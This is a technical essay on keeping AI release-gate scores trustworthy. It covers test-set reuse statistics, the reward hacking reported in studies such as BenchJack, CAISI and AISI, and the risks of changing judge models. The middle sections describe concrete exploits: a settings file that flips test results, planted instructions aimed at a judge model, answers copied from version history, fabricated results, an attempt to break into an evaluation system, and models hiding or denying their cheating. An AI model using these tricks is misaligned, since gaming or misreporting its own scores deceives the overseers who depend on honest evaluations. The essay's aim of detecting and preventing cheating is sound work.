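For 32 tests, a tolerance of 5 points and a reliability of 0.9999, the formula for fixed candidates gives (3.466 + 9.210) / 0.005, which rounds up to 2,536 questions. The adaptive formula gives (22.181 + 9.210) / 0.005, which rounds up to 6,279. Both results match the table in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*.

Shrinking the tolerance to one point requires 25 times as many questions, about 157,000 in the adaptive case. Comparing two models roughly quadruples the number again, because each score can be off by only half the tolerance. For common kinds of condition, Renggli and colleagues found ways to cut the number of labels by up to two orders of magnitude. For example, a question that both models answer the same way can't affect the difference between their scores, so nobody needs to label it.

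The example gate has a fixed 1,000 questions, so its developer has to solve for ε instead. The table shows the guaranteed margin. With 95% reliability over the whole series of tests, no measured score should exceed the true accuracy by more than this margin.

| How the developer uses the 1,000 questions | Candidates the guarantee must cover | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 1 | 3.9 |
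| 32 tests, all candidates fixed in advance | 32 | 5.7 |
| Up to 32 tests, set retired at the first pass | 32 | 5.7 |
| Up to 32 tests, set retired at the second pass | 528 | 6.8 |
| Up to 32 tests, set retired at the third pass | 5,488 | 7.6 |
| 32 tests, developers see every pass or fail | 4.3 billion | 11.2 |
| 32 tests, developers see every exact score | about 10⁹³ | 33 |

To guarantee a true accuracy of 85%, the developer would have to require a score of 88.9% on a single test, but 96.2% over 32 adaptive tests. Reducing the adaptive margin to 3.9 points, the same as for a single test, would take about 8,400 questions. Retiring the set after a few passes requires far fewer questions, because the guarantee then has far fewer histories to cover. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) uses the same kind of count to choose the size of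 a test set for a coding agent that revises its own skills. The last row shows that reporting exact scores makes the guarantee useless, because each test can then have 1,001 outcomes instead of two.

### How much overfitting happens in practice

These margins hold against any developer, even one trying to reconstruct the answers, so they are wider than ordinary work requires. They are also wide because Hoeffding's inequality covers the most variable case, an accuracy near 50%. At 83% accuracy, a standard calculation gives a margin of about 2 points for one test, half the margin that Hoeffding's inequality guarantees.

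The count of candidates exaggerates the risk more, because it treats 4.3 billion hypothetical models as separate chances to be fooled. Successive versions of a model make mostly the same mistakes, so the chance errors in their scores are mostly shared. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) proves tighter limits on overfitting for models that often agree. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) shows that questions with many possible answers are harder to exploit than yes-or-no questions.

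Early researchers expected the reuse of test sets to do more damage than later studies found. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) pointed to Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, where scores on the reused test set often turned out to be inflated. But a later study of about a hundred Kaggle competitions, summarised in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), found little sign of substantial overfitting. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell, but the models kept almost the same order, and each point gained on the old tests corresponded to more than a point on the new ones. The gains should have shrunk on the new tests if they had come from quirks of the old ones.

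In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 fairly small models to compare choosing training settings on a separate validation set with choosing them on the test set itself, which textbooks advise against. Using the test set inflated scores on all five benchmarks, but often by less than other sources of variation, such as the data split. Rankings barely changed when every model was tuned the same way. But a comparison is unfair if the developer has tuned the candidate on the gate's questions and the current model on other data.

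Reusing test questions can also put a new candidate at a disadvantage. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) points out that if the current model won an earlier selection on the same questions, its score includes some luck, which a new candidate has to beat. If the current model was the best of 32 equally good models, an equally good candidate would trail it by about 2.5 points on average. This makes a direct comparison stricter, provided that the team hasn't tuned the candidate on those questions too. It doesn't make a fixed pass mark of 850 stricter, because the current model's luck isn't there to offset the candidate's.

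AI agents now do some of this searching and can try far more candidates than people can. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had agents based on Claude develop models for eight tasks, with up to several hundred attempts per task. The scores that guided the agents stayed close to the scores on data not used during development. The researchers suggest that successful strategies are too simple to rely much on quirks of the test. As a check, they had a fresh agent rebuild each improved model from the training data and a description of at most 32 tokens. The rebuilt model came within 5% of the original's performance, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases.

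When the researchers gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the score at all costs, 38 of 102 saved models did more than 10% better on the validation data than on untouched data. Access to the examples made the validation results far less reliable than access to hundreds of scores had.

A repeatedly used test can approve many bad changes even when it overstates the total improvement only slightly. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that classifies types of forest cover. Each run lasted 200 rounds and used the same 2,000 test examples throughout. Always promoting the best-scoring change raised true accuracy by 7.0 points, and the test overstated that gain by only 0.43 points. Yet over 30 runs, 75 of about 390 promotions, nearly one in five, made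 the program no better or made it worse, and a release gate using the same rule would have shipped those versions.

The forest task is much simpler than testing a language model, so the rate itself may not carry over. However, *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) reports a related failure in language-model agents. GEPA, an automatic method for improving agents, raised the score on a fixed set of tasks, but the gains shrank or turned into losses on new tasks.

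### Revealing less with each test

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a test set that can safely answer a very large number of questions about candidates. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, uses an open set that developers can study freely and a secret holdout. It works like this:

1. Score the candidate on both sets.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as one point plus a little random noise, report the open-set score. The developers learn only that the holdout roughly agrees.
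3. If they differ by more, report the holdout score with random noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics about a group without exposing any one person's data. Here it protects individual questions. Replacing any one question would hardly change the probability of each result the holdout reports, so developers can't learn much about that question's quirks. With n questions, the holdout can check a number of candidates that grows exponentially with n, as long as fewer than roughly n² of them overfit.

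That guarantee applies only to very large datasets. With 32 tests, a tolerance of 5 points, 95% reliability and a budget of one, the formula in the proof requires about 4.8 million questions. Its constants are loose, and a developer could run the same steps on 1,000 questions with less noise, but the proof would not cover that.

The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt proposed as a defence against their own attack, is easier to use:

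1. Score the new submission.
2. Compare it with the best score published so far.
3. If it is better by more than a set step, publish the new score, rounded to the nearest step.
4. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

Developers therefore learn nothing from small changes in score. With k submissions and n questions, the error is at most proportional to the cube root of log(k)/n, whereas publishing every score allows errors that grow with √(k/n). In the simulated attack, the ordinary leaderboard became badly biased and the Ladder only slightly. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own method, though that competition had little overfitting to remove. Blum and Hardt suggest that many developers already follow something like the Ladder without knowing it, because they use the test only to see whether the latest model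 clearly beats the previous best.

A second version of the Ladder sets the step automatically, by dividing the standard deviation of the question-by-question differences between the two models by √n. For the earlier example of a candidate that fixes 40 answers and breaks 30, the step is about 8.4 questions. The net gain of 10 is larger, so the Ladder would publish the improvement.

REUSE, the system that Sun and colleagues propose, would reject the candidate. It uses only the questions that exactly one of the two models answers correctly, and calculates how often equally good models would produce a split at least this favourable to the candidate. For a split of 40 to 30, that is about 14% of the time. REUSE then divides an overall error allowance, say 5%, among all the comparisons that any history of decisions could lead to. With one candidate per round, the first comparison gets at most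 1.25%. By the 32nd round, after three promotions, the allowance for a comparison falls to about one in two billion.

In the forest experiment with 2,000 examples, REUSE made no false promotions. It raised true accuracy by 7.0 points with about three promotions per run, while always promoting the best scorer took 13 to achieve the same gain. A simpler method that divided the allowance evenly over every possible test also avoided false promotions but gained only 2.35 points.

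All these methods assume an accurate count of each participant's submissions. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test questions the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls. Teams within a company that test separately and then share their results are like one participant with several accounts.

### Running a gate on a budget

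A developer can apply most of this with simple rules. The first is to set a budget of tests for each question set before testing the first candidate. The service that holds the questions should enforce the budget across the whole company and count every run that produces a result, including reruns and runs of abandoned candidates. The developer can use the table to choose the budget. If it accepts a guaranteed margin of 7.6 points on 1,000 questions, it can allow 32 tests and retire the set at the third pass. If it needs a smaller margin, it has to write more questions or allow fewer tests.

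The gate should report only a pass or a fail, without scores or lists of failed questions. Withholding these details may hinder development less than engineers expect. When Bertran and colleagues told their agents only whether each model had beaten the previous best, the agents did as well as with exact scores, or slightly better, on all eight tasks. Developers need to see individual mistakes to fix them, so they should have a separate development set. Safety tests may need an exception. If a candidate fails by giving dangerous instructions, the people who must repair it need to see what happened, and the developer should then stop treating the revealed questions as held out.

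Question sets also need to be rotated. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) suggests keeping several test sets and demoting each one to a validation set after a round of use. A new set may be harder or easier than the last, as the rebuilt image benchmarks were, so a pass mark of 850 may no longer represent the same level of ability. Running the current model on both sets before the switch shows roughly how far to move the mark.

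The final safeguard is a reserve set that the developer keeps out of development and uses once, just before release. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) follows this pattern for one of the methods it tests, using one set of questions to decide whether to accept a new skill and another to measure the final result. Holding questions in reserve makes each test less precise. Splitting 1,000 questions into two sets of 500 raises the guaranteed margin for a single test from 3.9 to 5.5 points.

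A reserve set is fresh only for the first decision that depends on it. If a developer uses the same 1,000 reserve questions for ten releases and the team sees each verdict, the guaranteed margin of error grows from 3.9 to 7.0 percentage points. The margin also grows within a single release if the candidate fails, the team repairs it in response, and the developer tests the repaired version on the same questions.

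## Models that change or mislead their own scorer

A candidate that can interfere with the marking can get a false score even if the developer keeps the test questions secret and uses them only once. The risk is greatest with agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands and editing files. The harness collects results from the computer the agent works on, and if it accepts whatever it finds there, the agent controls part of its own score. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task.

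SWE-bench, the family of programming tests that includes SWE-bench Verified, has a simple version of this fault. The agent receives a real bug report from an open-source project and submits a patch, a set of changes to the code. The harness applies the patch inside a container, a closed-off software environment, and runs the project's tests. It first restores the known test files, so an agent gains nothing by rewriting them. But it leaves in place any new files the agent has added, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* The testing program automatically loads a certain kind of settings file, which can change the reported result of every test, and nine lines of code were enough to turn failures into passes.

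Security engineers would say that this design puts the trust boundary in the wrong place. A trust boundary separates the parts of a system that the designer relies on from the parts that someone else may control. SWE-bench's harness relies on the test report, but the report comes from a container where the agent's code runs.

### Eight classes of flaw

Wang and colleagues reviewed known cases of reward hacking and sorted their causes into eight classes. All of these examples come from public benchmarks:

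| Class of flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Poor isolation | SWE-bench Verified runs the agent's code and the tests in the same container. |
| Answers shipped with the test | NetArena, a test of network management, has 5,000 questions and their answers in its public code repository. |
| Agent's code running inside the scorer | AgentBench's database test executes some answers as program code while marking them. |
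| Instructions aimed at the judge model | WebArena, a test of web browsing, pastes the agent's answer into the judge's prompt with nothing to mark it off. |
| Weak text matching | WebArena often accepts any answer that contains the right one, so a list of all the numbers from 0 to 999 passes many tasks. |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | MLE-bench, a machine-learning test, records no score if the marking crashes, and later steps don't count this as a failure. |
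| Trusting untrusted output | FrontierSWE, a programming test, reads the final score from a file that the agent can write in advance. |
| Excessive permissions | An AgentBench container runs with administrator rights and can reach the software that controls the host machine's containers. |

Flaws from different classes often combine. The FrontierSWE flaw, for example, also depends on poor isolation, because the agent and the scorer use the same environment one after the other. Excessive permissions rarely break a test on their own, but they can let an agent use a small fault elsewhere to take control of the whole machine.

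### An audit of ten benchmarks

New benchmarks appear too quickly for people to check each one, so Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to do the checking. The agent first maps every point where the tested model's output reaches the scorer. It then looks for each class of flaw, writes an exploit, and runs it to see what it scores. The exploit must start the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions available to a model during a real test.

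BenchJack examined ten popular benchmarks and reported 219 distinct flaws. It produced a working exploit for each benchmark, and on nine of them the exploit got a near-perfect score without solving any tasks. AgentBench was the exception, because its tasks differ too much for one exploit to work on all of them. Most of the flaws had little effect on the overall score. The large effects came from a few design faults that applied to every task, most often poor isolation and trust in untrusted output.

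The researchers then had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones when it attacked the repaired versions. Only four of the repairs cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half. On those benchmarks (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro), up to three rounds of attack and repair reduced the share from near 100% to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable after the first repair. Fixing individual vulnerabilities doesn't help much if the agent and the scorer share an environment, because the agent can usually find another exploit.

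The zeros mean only that BenchJack found no further exploits. The attacker and the repairer both ran on the same coding tool, Claude Code, so they may well have missed the same exploits. The four benchmarks were also the ones that had responded best to the first repair, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would work on a badly designed test.

An auditor's exploit proves that a benchmark can award a high score for no work, but not that any published score is false. BenchJack could study the scoring code in advance and was told to beat it. A model in an ordinary evaluation is told to do the task, and it may never look at the scoring files, or may look and still do the work honestly. To find out how often models cheat without being told to, researchers have to examine ordinary runs.

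### How often models cheat unprompted

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old test logs for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define this as solving a task through a gap between what it should measure and how the evaluators built it, in a way that undermines the measurement. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models data-processing and programming tasks that had both an honest solution and possible shortcuts. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), in *OWE-Bench*, reviewed 2,912 attempts by 14 recent models at engineering tasks lasting 4 to 18 hours. Their rates are hard to compare because each study counts something different:

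| Study | What it counts | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Edelman | Successes that depended on cheating | 0.1% to 4.8%, depending on the test and the type of cheating |
| Thaman | Runs whose logs show any of six kinds of exploit | 0% to 13.9%, depending on the model |
| Cole and colleagues | Runs whose commands show a deliberate attempt, even a failed one | 1.3% overall, 5.3% for the worst model |

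Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating more broadly, to include any action outside a task's scope or against its rules. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested on cybersecurity tasks sometimes tried to cheat, and more capable models didn't do so consistently more or less often. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These tasks ask the model to hack a target, which may make it more likely than usual to attack the system it runs in.

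Failed attempts are much more common than successful ones. CAISI found models trying to edit SWE-bench Verified's tests, but the edits had no effect because the harness restores the tests before scoring. All the models it tested on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, tried at least once to guess the secret answer, and none succeeded. The highest success rate, 4.8%, was on an internal version of CVE-Bench, where the model has to attack a server through a particular software flaw. Several models knocked the server offline by cruder means, such as flooding it with random data, and the scorer accepted the result.

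Rates this low can still decide whether a candidate passes a release gate. In the example gate, the candidate is 20 correct answers short. Cheating on tasks at random would be as inefficient as memorising leaked questions, so the candidate would need about 118 successes. But if it cheats only when it is stuck, each success adds a correct answer, so 20 are enough. A rate of 4.8% could add as many as 48 correct answers. The two types of successful cheating that CAISI found on SWE-bench Verified made up about 0.3% of runs, which would add only three.

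Thaman's results suggest that models cheat more when tasks are harder to solve honestly. Harder versions of the tasks offered the same shortcuts but took about twice as many steps to solve honestly, and all 13 models cheated more on them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cheating rate rose from 0% to 1.8%, which could be chance, but an increase across all 13 models is unlikely to be. When tasks formed a chain, cheating rose sharply at the fifth step, the first whose result the agent couldn't check. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that behaves well on easy tests will also behave well on hard ones.

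Training also seems to matter a lot. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share the same design and early training, but R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning. V3 cheated in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%. Their later training differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Small differences in this study deserve little weight. Thaman describes ten examples of each type of task, with six steps in each, so a single exploit in those 60 steps would be a rate of 1.7%, but the paper reports rates as low as 0.3% for a type of task.

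If reinforcement learning does encourage cheating, developers have a reason not to share scoring code between training and the release gate. Training could repeatedly reward a model for exploiting a flaw in the shared code, so the finished model would already be practiced at exploiting it when tested at the gate. Some sharing is convenient and probably common. For example, Poolside, which builds coding models, uses one code-execution platform for both reinforcement learning and evaluation.

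### Answers left within reach

An agent taking a programming test can sometimes find the answers in the project's version history. The agent starts with a copy of the project from before its programmers fixed a bug. If the test container also holds the later history, the agent can look up the real fix and copy it. Unlike contamination, this doesn't require the answer to have been in the training data. IQuest-Coder-V1's makers claimed it scored 81.4% on SWE-bench, but Wang and colleagues report that it got about a quarter of its correct answers from the history. Without the history, its score could have been as low as 61%, depending on how many of those tasks it would have solved without copying.

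Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) found that models could cheat on the official versions of all four agent benchmarks it used, either through leaked history or by searching the web for the solution. Poolside removed the history from the affected containers, offered its fixes to the benchmarks' maintainers and used the repaired versions for every score it reported. It also built a judge model to look for these two tricks in its own models' runs and, after people reviewed the results, found no significant cheating.

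An agent with internet access can still find answers after the history is removed. On two of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, CAISI found that OpenAI's o3 had downloaded a newer version of the software it was asked to fix and used it to produce a successful fix. CAISI had allowed internet access so that agents could install the software they needed. On Cybench, o3 and GPT-5 found published solutions online. CAISI also discovered that it had left the answer to one puzzle in a settings file, where agents had found it.

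### Answers written to sway a judge model

A candidate may be able to mislead a judge model without access to any files. The harness usually combines the marking instructions and the candidate's answer into one prompt, and the judge may follow instructions from either part. Planting instructions in text that a model will process is called prompt injection. In Wang and colleagues' example from WebArena, the answer asserts that the user's request was satisfied, that the marking rules require a verdict of "correct", and that the judge should ignore anything to the contrary. One judge call decides the result for the whole task, so one successful injection earns full marks.

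It isn't clear how often this happens in practice. The studies of ordinary runs described above mostly used tasks that a program can score, so they give no rate for it. In the BenchJack audit, prompt injection was among the less serious flaws and wasn't a major flaw in any of the ten benchmarks. Its effect depends on which model does the judging. But Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Raina and colleagues showed that adversarial text can manipulate judge models. A candidate could also learn a mild form of this manipulation in training, such as ending every answer with an assurance that it meets all the requirements.

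The BenchJack team's checklist for benchmark designers has five defences:

1. Put clear markers around the candidate's answer so that the judge can tell it from the instructions.
2. Remove or neutralise anything in the answer that looks like an instruction.
3. Make the judge reply in a fixed format.
4. Show the judge specific claims or actions taken from the answer instead of the full text.
5. Compare the judge's verdicts with rule-based checks where possible.

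The first three defenses are easy to add but weak. Markers don't force a judge to ignore the text between them, and a candidate that has learned the markers can write them into its answer. A filter may miss a cleverly worded instruction or delete a legitimate part of the answer. A fixed format makes the verdict easy to read but no more likely to be right. Showing the judge only extracted claims gives the candidate fewer ways to sway it, as long as the program that extracts them can't be manipulated in the same way. Rule-based checks offer the best protection because persuasive wording has no effect on them, but they can't assess everything that makes an open-ended answer good.

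Cole and colleagues avoid the problem by not using a judge model. They score only what they can run, measure or simulate, and cite the risk of inserted text as one reason. A developer who has to assess helpfulness or tone can't do that, but can at least test the judge by adding persuasive text to answers that people have already marked as wrong and checking that they still fail. The developer would have to repeat the test whenever the judge model changes, since the new one may be easier to fool.

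The judge also needs its own network connection. WebArena sent the agent's and the judge's requests to the same address. BenchJack's exploit put a fake model at that address to answer both, which no wording in the judge's prompt could have prevented.

### Putting the scorer out of reach

Ordinary security measures can prevent most of the cheating seen so far. Thaman reran the tasks after restricting file access, protecting the scoring files, checking each step and varying the intermediate results. The share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Protecting the scoring files had the largest effect, followed by restricting file access.

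The most important measure is to score the work in a separate, clean environment:

1. Stop the agent and freeze its submission.
2. Copy out only the files that the task asked for.
3. Start a fresh machine without internet access, and load the harness's own copies of the tests after checking their hashes.
4. Run the submission there, and let a program that the submission can't alter decide whether it passes.

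The second and fourth steps matter as much as the new machine. If the harness copied the agent's entire folder, it would also copy SWE-bench's troublesome settings file, which would change the results on the new machine too. Even the requested files may contain hostile code, which should not run in the same process as the scoring code.

OWE-Bench uses a separate offline scorer of this kind, and no attempt to tamper with it raised a score. In one run, a model called Inkling edited the tool that collects an agent's changes, to hide its changes to forbidden files. This failed because the scorer used its own copy of the code. The evidence is limited, since only 38 of the 2,912 runs contained any kind of attempt. But while building the benchmark, the team told agents to get high scores without doing the work, including in trials where they could read the scorer's source code. A separate scorer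 doesn't protect against an employee who can edit the harness itself.

The harness should also treat everything the candidate produces as untrusted. It should read answers as data, never execute them as code, reject anything in the wrong format, and recalculate results instead of accepting the candidate's figures. In one of Thaman's tasks, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. It read the submission checker, found that the checker never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with made-up but plausible results. The submission passed the visible checks, and only a recalculation on hidden data exposed it.

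Crashes and missing answers should count as failures. If the harness in the example gate left crashed questions out of the total, the candidate would need to crash the scoring on only 24 of the 170 questions it gets wrong to pass, because 830 correct answers out of 976 is just over 85%.

The developer then has to remove any answers the agent could reach, including version histories, leftover solution files and settings that mention the answer. Cutting off the internet removes many more answers but can make a task less realistic. CAISI decided to run coding tests fully offline but lets cybersecurity tests install software and reach a list of approved sites, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. OWE-Bench lets agents search a stored copy of the web from before the tasks were public. When Cole and colleagues compared five models with and without this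 search, average scores differed by only 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, so blocking the web may have little effect on scores for tasks like these. If the answers are already public, as in NetArena, isolation can't help and the developer needs new questions.

Agents should also have only the permissions that a task requires. They rarely need administrator rights, and they should never be able to write to the scoring files or control the host machine. AISI once gave a model a cybersecurity task that a setup error had made impossible. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's evaluation system, and set off a security alert. The attempt failed, but AISI says it could have worked against a less secure system. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that had already cheated on a cybersecurity test. They then put great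 effort into satisfying a further check, but gained no extra marks because OpenAI's scorer never made that check.

Before using a test, the developer should run a do-nothing agent that submits an empty answer to every task. Any task that gives it credit has faulty scoring. Poolside keeps only training tasks where an empty solution fails and the known correct one passes. Checking with empty answers takes little effort but misses many flaws. For example, an empty submission would score zero on SWE-bench despite the settings-file flaw, because it contains nothing that exploits the flaw. The developer should therefore also try some simple cheats, such as WebArena's list of every number, and have a capable agent attack the whole gate, as BenchJack does.

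### Reading the transcripts

Some cheating will get past these controls, so developers also review transcripts, which record what an agent did and, where available, its written reasoning. People can't read all of them. For example, Claude Fable 5.2, the top-scoring model on OWE-Bench, used an average of 211 million tokens per task. Evaluators therefore have other models read the transcripts and pass suspicious ones to people.

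CAISI recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much and refining their instructions as people check the results. Its reviewers became more reliable once they had the intended solution and examples of cheating and acceptable behaviour. Combining the verdicts of several reviewers reduced the effect of any one model's mistakes. Clearer rules in the tasks also reduced false alarms. CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench, for example, didn't say that the model had to use the specified flaw to bring down the server.

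Reviewers can't count on models to reveal that they cheated. Models that AISI asked about their own runs didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. In Thaman's study, among models whose reasoning was visible, 28% of exploits came with no stated justification. Wang and colleagues cite an Anthropic report of a model that deleted its exploit after using it. Reviewers therefore have to look at what the model did, and the harness should record its actions somewhere the agent can't reach.

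It is also hard to know how much cheating the reviewers miss. Thaman checked 50 runs that the automatic classifier had cleared and found no cheating, but a sample of 50 can't rule out cheating in nearly 6% of the cleared runs, which is close to the overall rate the study measured. Cole and colleagues had models read every run and people check every case included in the count. The human checks remove false accusations but don't find cheating that the models overlooked.

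A gate also needs a rule for runs in which a reviewer finds cheating. CAISI suggests discarding these runs if they are rare and automatically counting them as failures if they are common. For a release decision, it is safer to count them all as failures. If a model cheats mostly when it is stuck, discarding those runs removes questions it would probably have got wrong, which raises its score just as leaving out crashed runs does.

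## Replacing the model that grades the answers

A judge model can pass a weak candidate even if the candidate does nothing to influence the judge. Suppose the example gate asks for open-ended answers, and its judge has so far graded every answer accurately. The developer then switches to a judge that accepts all the right answers but also 12% of the wrong ones. The candidate gets about 170 questions wrong, and the new judge marks about 20 of them correct, so the candidate's average score rises from 83% to 85%.

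More generally, take a judge that accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share r of right ones. It gives a model with true accuracy p an average score of

a + (1 − a − r) · p

With a = 0.12 and r = 0, this is 0.12 + 0.88p. Real judges make both kinds of mistake, and a developer may have set the pass mark to allow for the old judge's mistakes. That pass mark causes problems if a or r changes and the developer doesn't adjust it.

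### Four ways a judge can change

A planned upgrade is the easiest case, because the developer knows the date and can test the new judge first.

A silent change by the provider is harder to notice. Many gates use a hosted judge, which runs on another company's servers, and that company can change the weights, the standing instructions or the serving software without telling anyone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 hosted endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a model) every hour for more than four months. They found about 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year at the provider Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. Their method also reacts to new hardware, so many of these changes may have been harmless. Other changes do harm, such as the infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025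 and went unnoticed for weeks (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*).

A provider can also serve a cheaper model under the same name. The clearest evidence concerns unofficial resellers, which offer well-known models at a discount or in countries where the developers don't sell them. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found that 187 research papers had used 17 such services. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the services, and 11 failed a check of whether their answers matched those typical of the model they claimed to serve. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through each of the three resellers. These results are weak evidence about official services, but a team that buys its judge from a reseller to save money runs a real risk that a different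 model will grade the answers.

Finally, someone who wants a candidate to pass can pick a lenient judge, since models can differ widely in their verdicts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026), six open models scored the same 220 research proposals, and some pairs from different model families disagreed on as many as 59% of the decisions to accept or reject. The person may well be able to justify the choice by pointing to a benchmark on which the lenient judge is the best one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared judges with human verdicts on four datasets and found that no model came first on all of them.

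### What an upgrade does to the scores

Yang and colleagues found little evidence that newer judges are better, though developers tend to assume that they are, or that they are at least stricter. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model (1.7 billion parameters) to the 4-billion version raised accuracy on a set of deliberately tricky comparisons from 46% to 62%. But the 32-billion version did no better than the smallest on another dataset, and none of the nine comparisons between neighbouring releases of the MiniMax models showed a reliable difference. Even two equally accurate judges may not be interchangeable, because they can be wrong about different answers.

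Zhang and Yang looked at how individual scores move. They froze a pool of 348 machine-learning research proposals, derived from conference submissions that human reviewers had already assessed. Then they had the old and new versions of three open models score them with the same prompt. They fixed the exact weights of each judge and registered the main analyses before collecting the scores, so a systematic difference had to come from the judge. They describe a judge's score for proposal x as

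s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here z(x) is a list of the judge's assessments of the proposal on criteria such as soundness and novelty, and w gives the weight of each criterion. The constant b raises or lowers every total, and the function g turns the total into a score. An upgrade can change any of the three, and each change needs a different remedy:

- **Origin.** If only b changes, the new judge is more generous or stricter with every proposal but keeps them in the same order. The developer can calibrate, which means converting old scores to the new scale or moving the pass mark.
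- **Order.** If w changes, some proposals overtake others. Two proposals with the same old score can get different new ones, so no conversion table works. The developer has to rescore everything with the new judge or keep the old one.
- **Resolution.** If g becomes too flat, good and bad proposals get almost the same score. There is nothing left to calibrate, and the developer should not use the new judge, at least with that prompt.

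Real upgrades combine these changes. The results below come from proposals outside the set used for calibration. The average change is given in standard deviations of the scores. Rank agreement is Kendall's τ, which is 1 when both versions rank the proposals in the same order.

| Upgrade | Average change | Rank agreement | Turnover in the top 30% | Pairs tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% | 18% |
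| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly chance | 0.51 | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% | 86% |

A newer grading model isn't necessarily stricter. Zhang and Yang describe the Qwen upgrade as mostly a change of origin, meaning a shift in the scale's zero point. A simple conversion fitted on a sample of the pool corrected most of the average shift, but the same kind of conversion explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed.

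Gemma's average score changed little, but its ranking of the proposals changed a lot. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on proposals that human reviewers had rated poorly and 0.43 more lenient on those they had rated highly. Its scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness scores, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. The new ranking was therefore probably an improvement, but the old scores could no longer be compared with the new ones.

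After the Mistral upgrade, the judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, which made the scores useless for comparing them. The new version still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it separated sound proposals from flawed ones better than its predecessor had. A gate that used its scores would accept nearly everything if the pass mark were just below the common score, and reject nearly everything if it were just above. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread, and the same upgrade caused no collapse when the task was reviewing code. How well a judge scores therefore depends on the combination of weights, prompt and task, and a developer can't assume that a model that grades one benchmark well will do the same on another.

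Some of the turnover is noise. When the same version of Qwen scored the proposals twice, at least a quarter of its top 30% changed. After accounting for this noise, Zhang and Yang attribute 12 percentage points of turnover to the Qwen upgrade, 35 to Gemma's and 14 to Mistral's. Their calculations imply a total turnover of about 34% for Mistral, far below the headline 59%. The exact figure doesn't mean much, because when 93% of the proposals share a score, a tie-break rule has to choose most of the top 30%.

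### Testing a new judge on known cases

Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 calls before a new judge scores anything important. It uses an anchor set, a fixed collection of items with trusted human labels. Theirs has 48 proposals, of which 12 are sound, 12 have known flaws and 24 are ordinary. Both versions score the anchors several times, and the developer checks three things in order:

1. Has the scale collapsed? If more than half the anchors get the same score, or the sound and flawed ones are less than 0.30 standard deviations apart, don't use the new judge.
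2. Has the order changed? If the two versions agree with each other less than each agrees with itself on a second try, rescore everything or keep the old judge.
3. Has the pass line moved? If the versions disagree on more than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions, calibrate.

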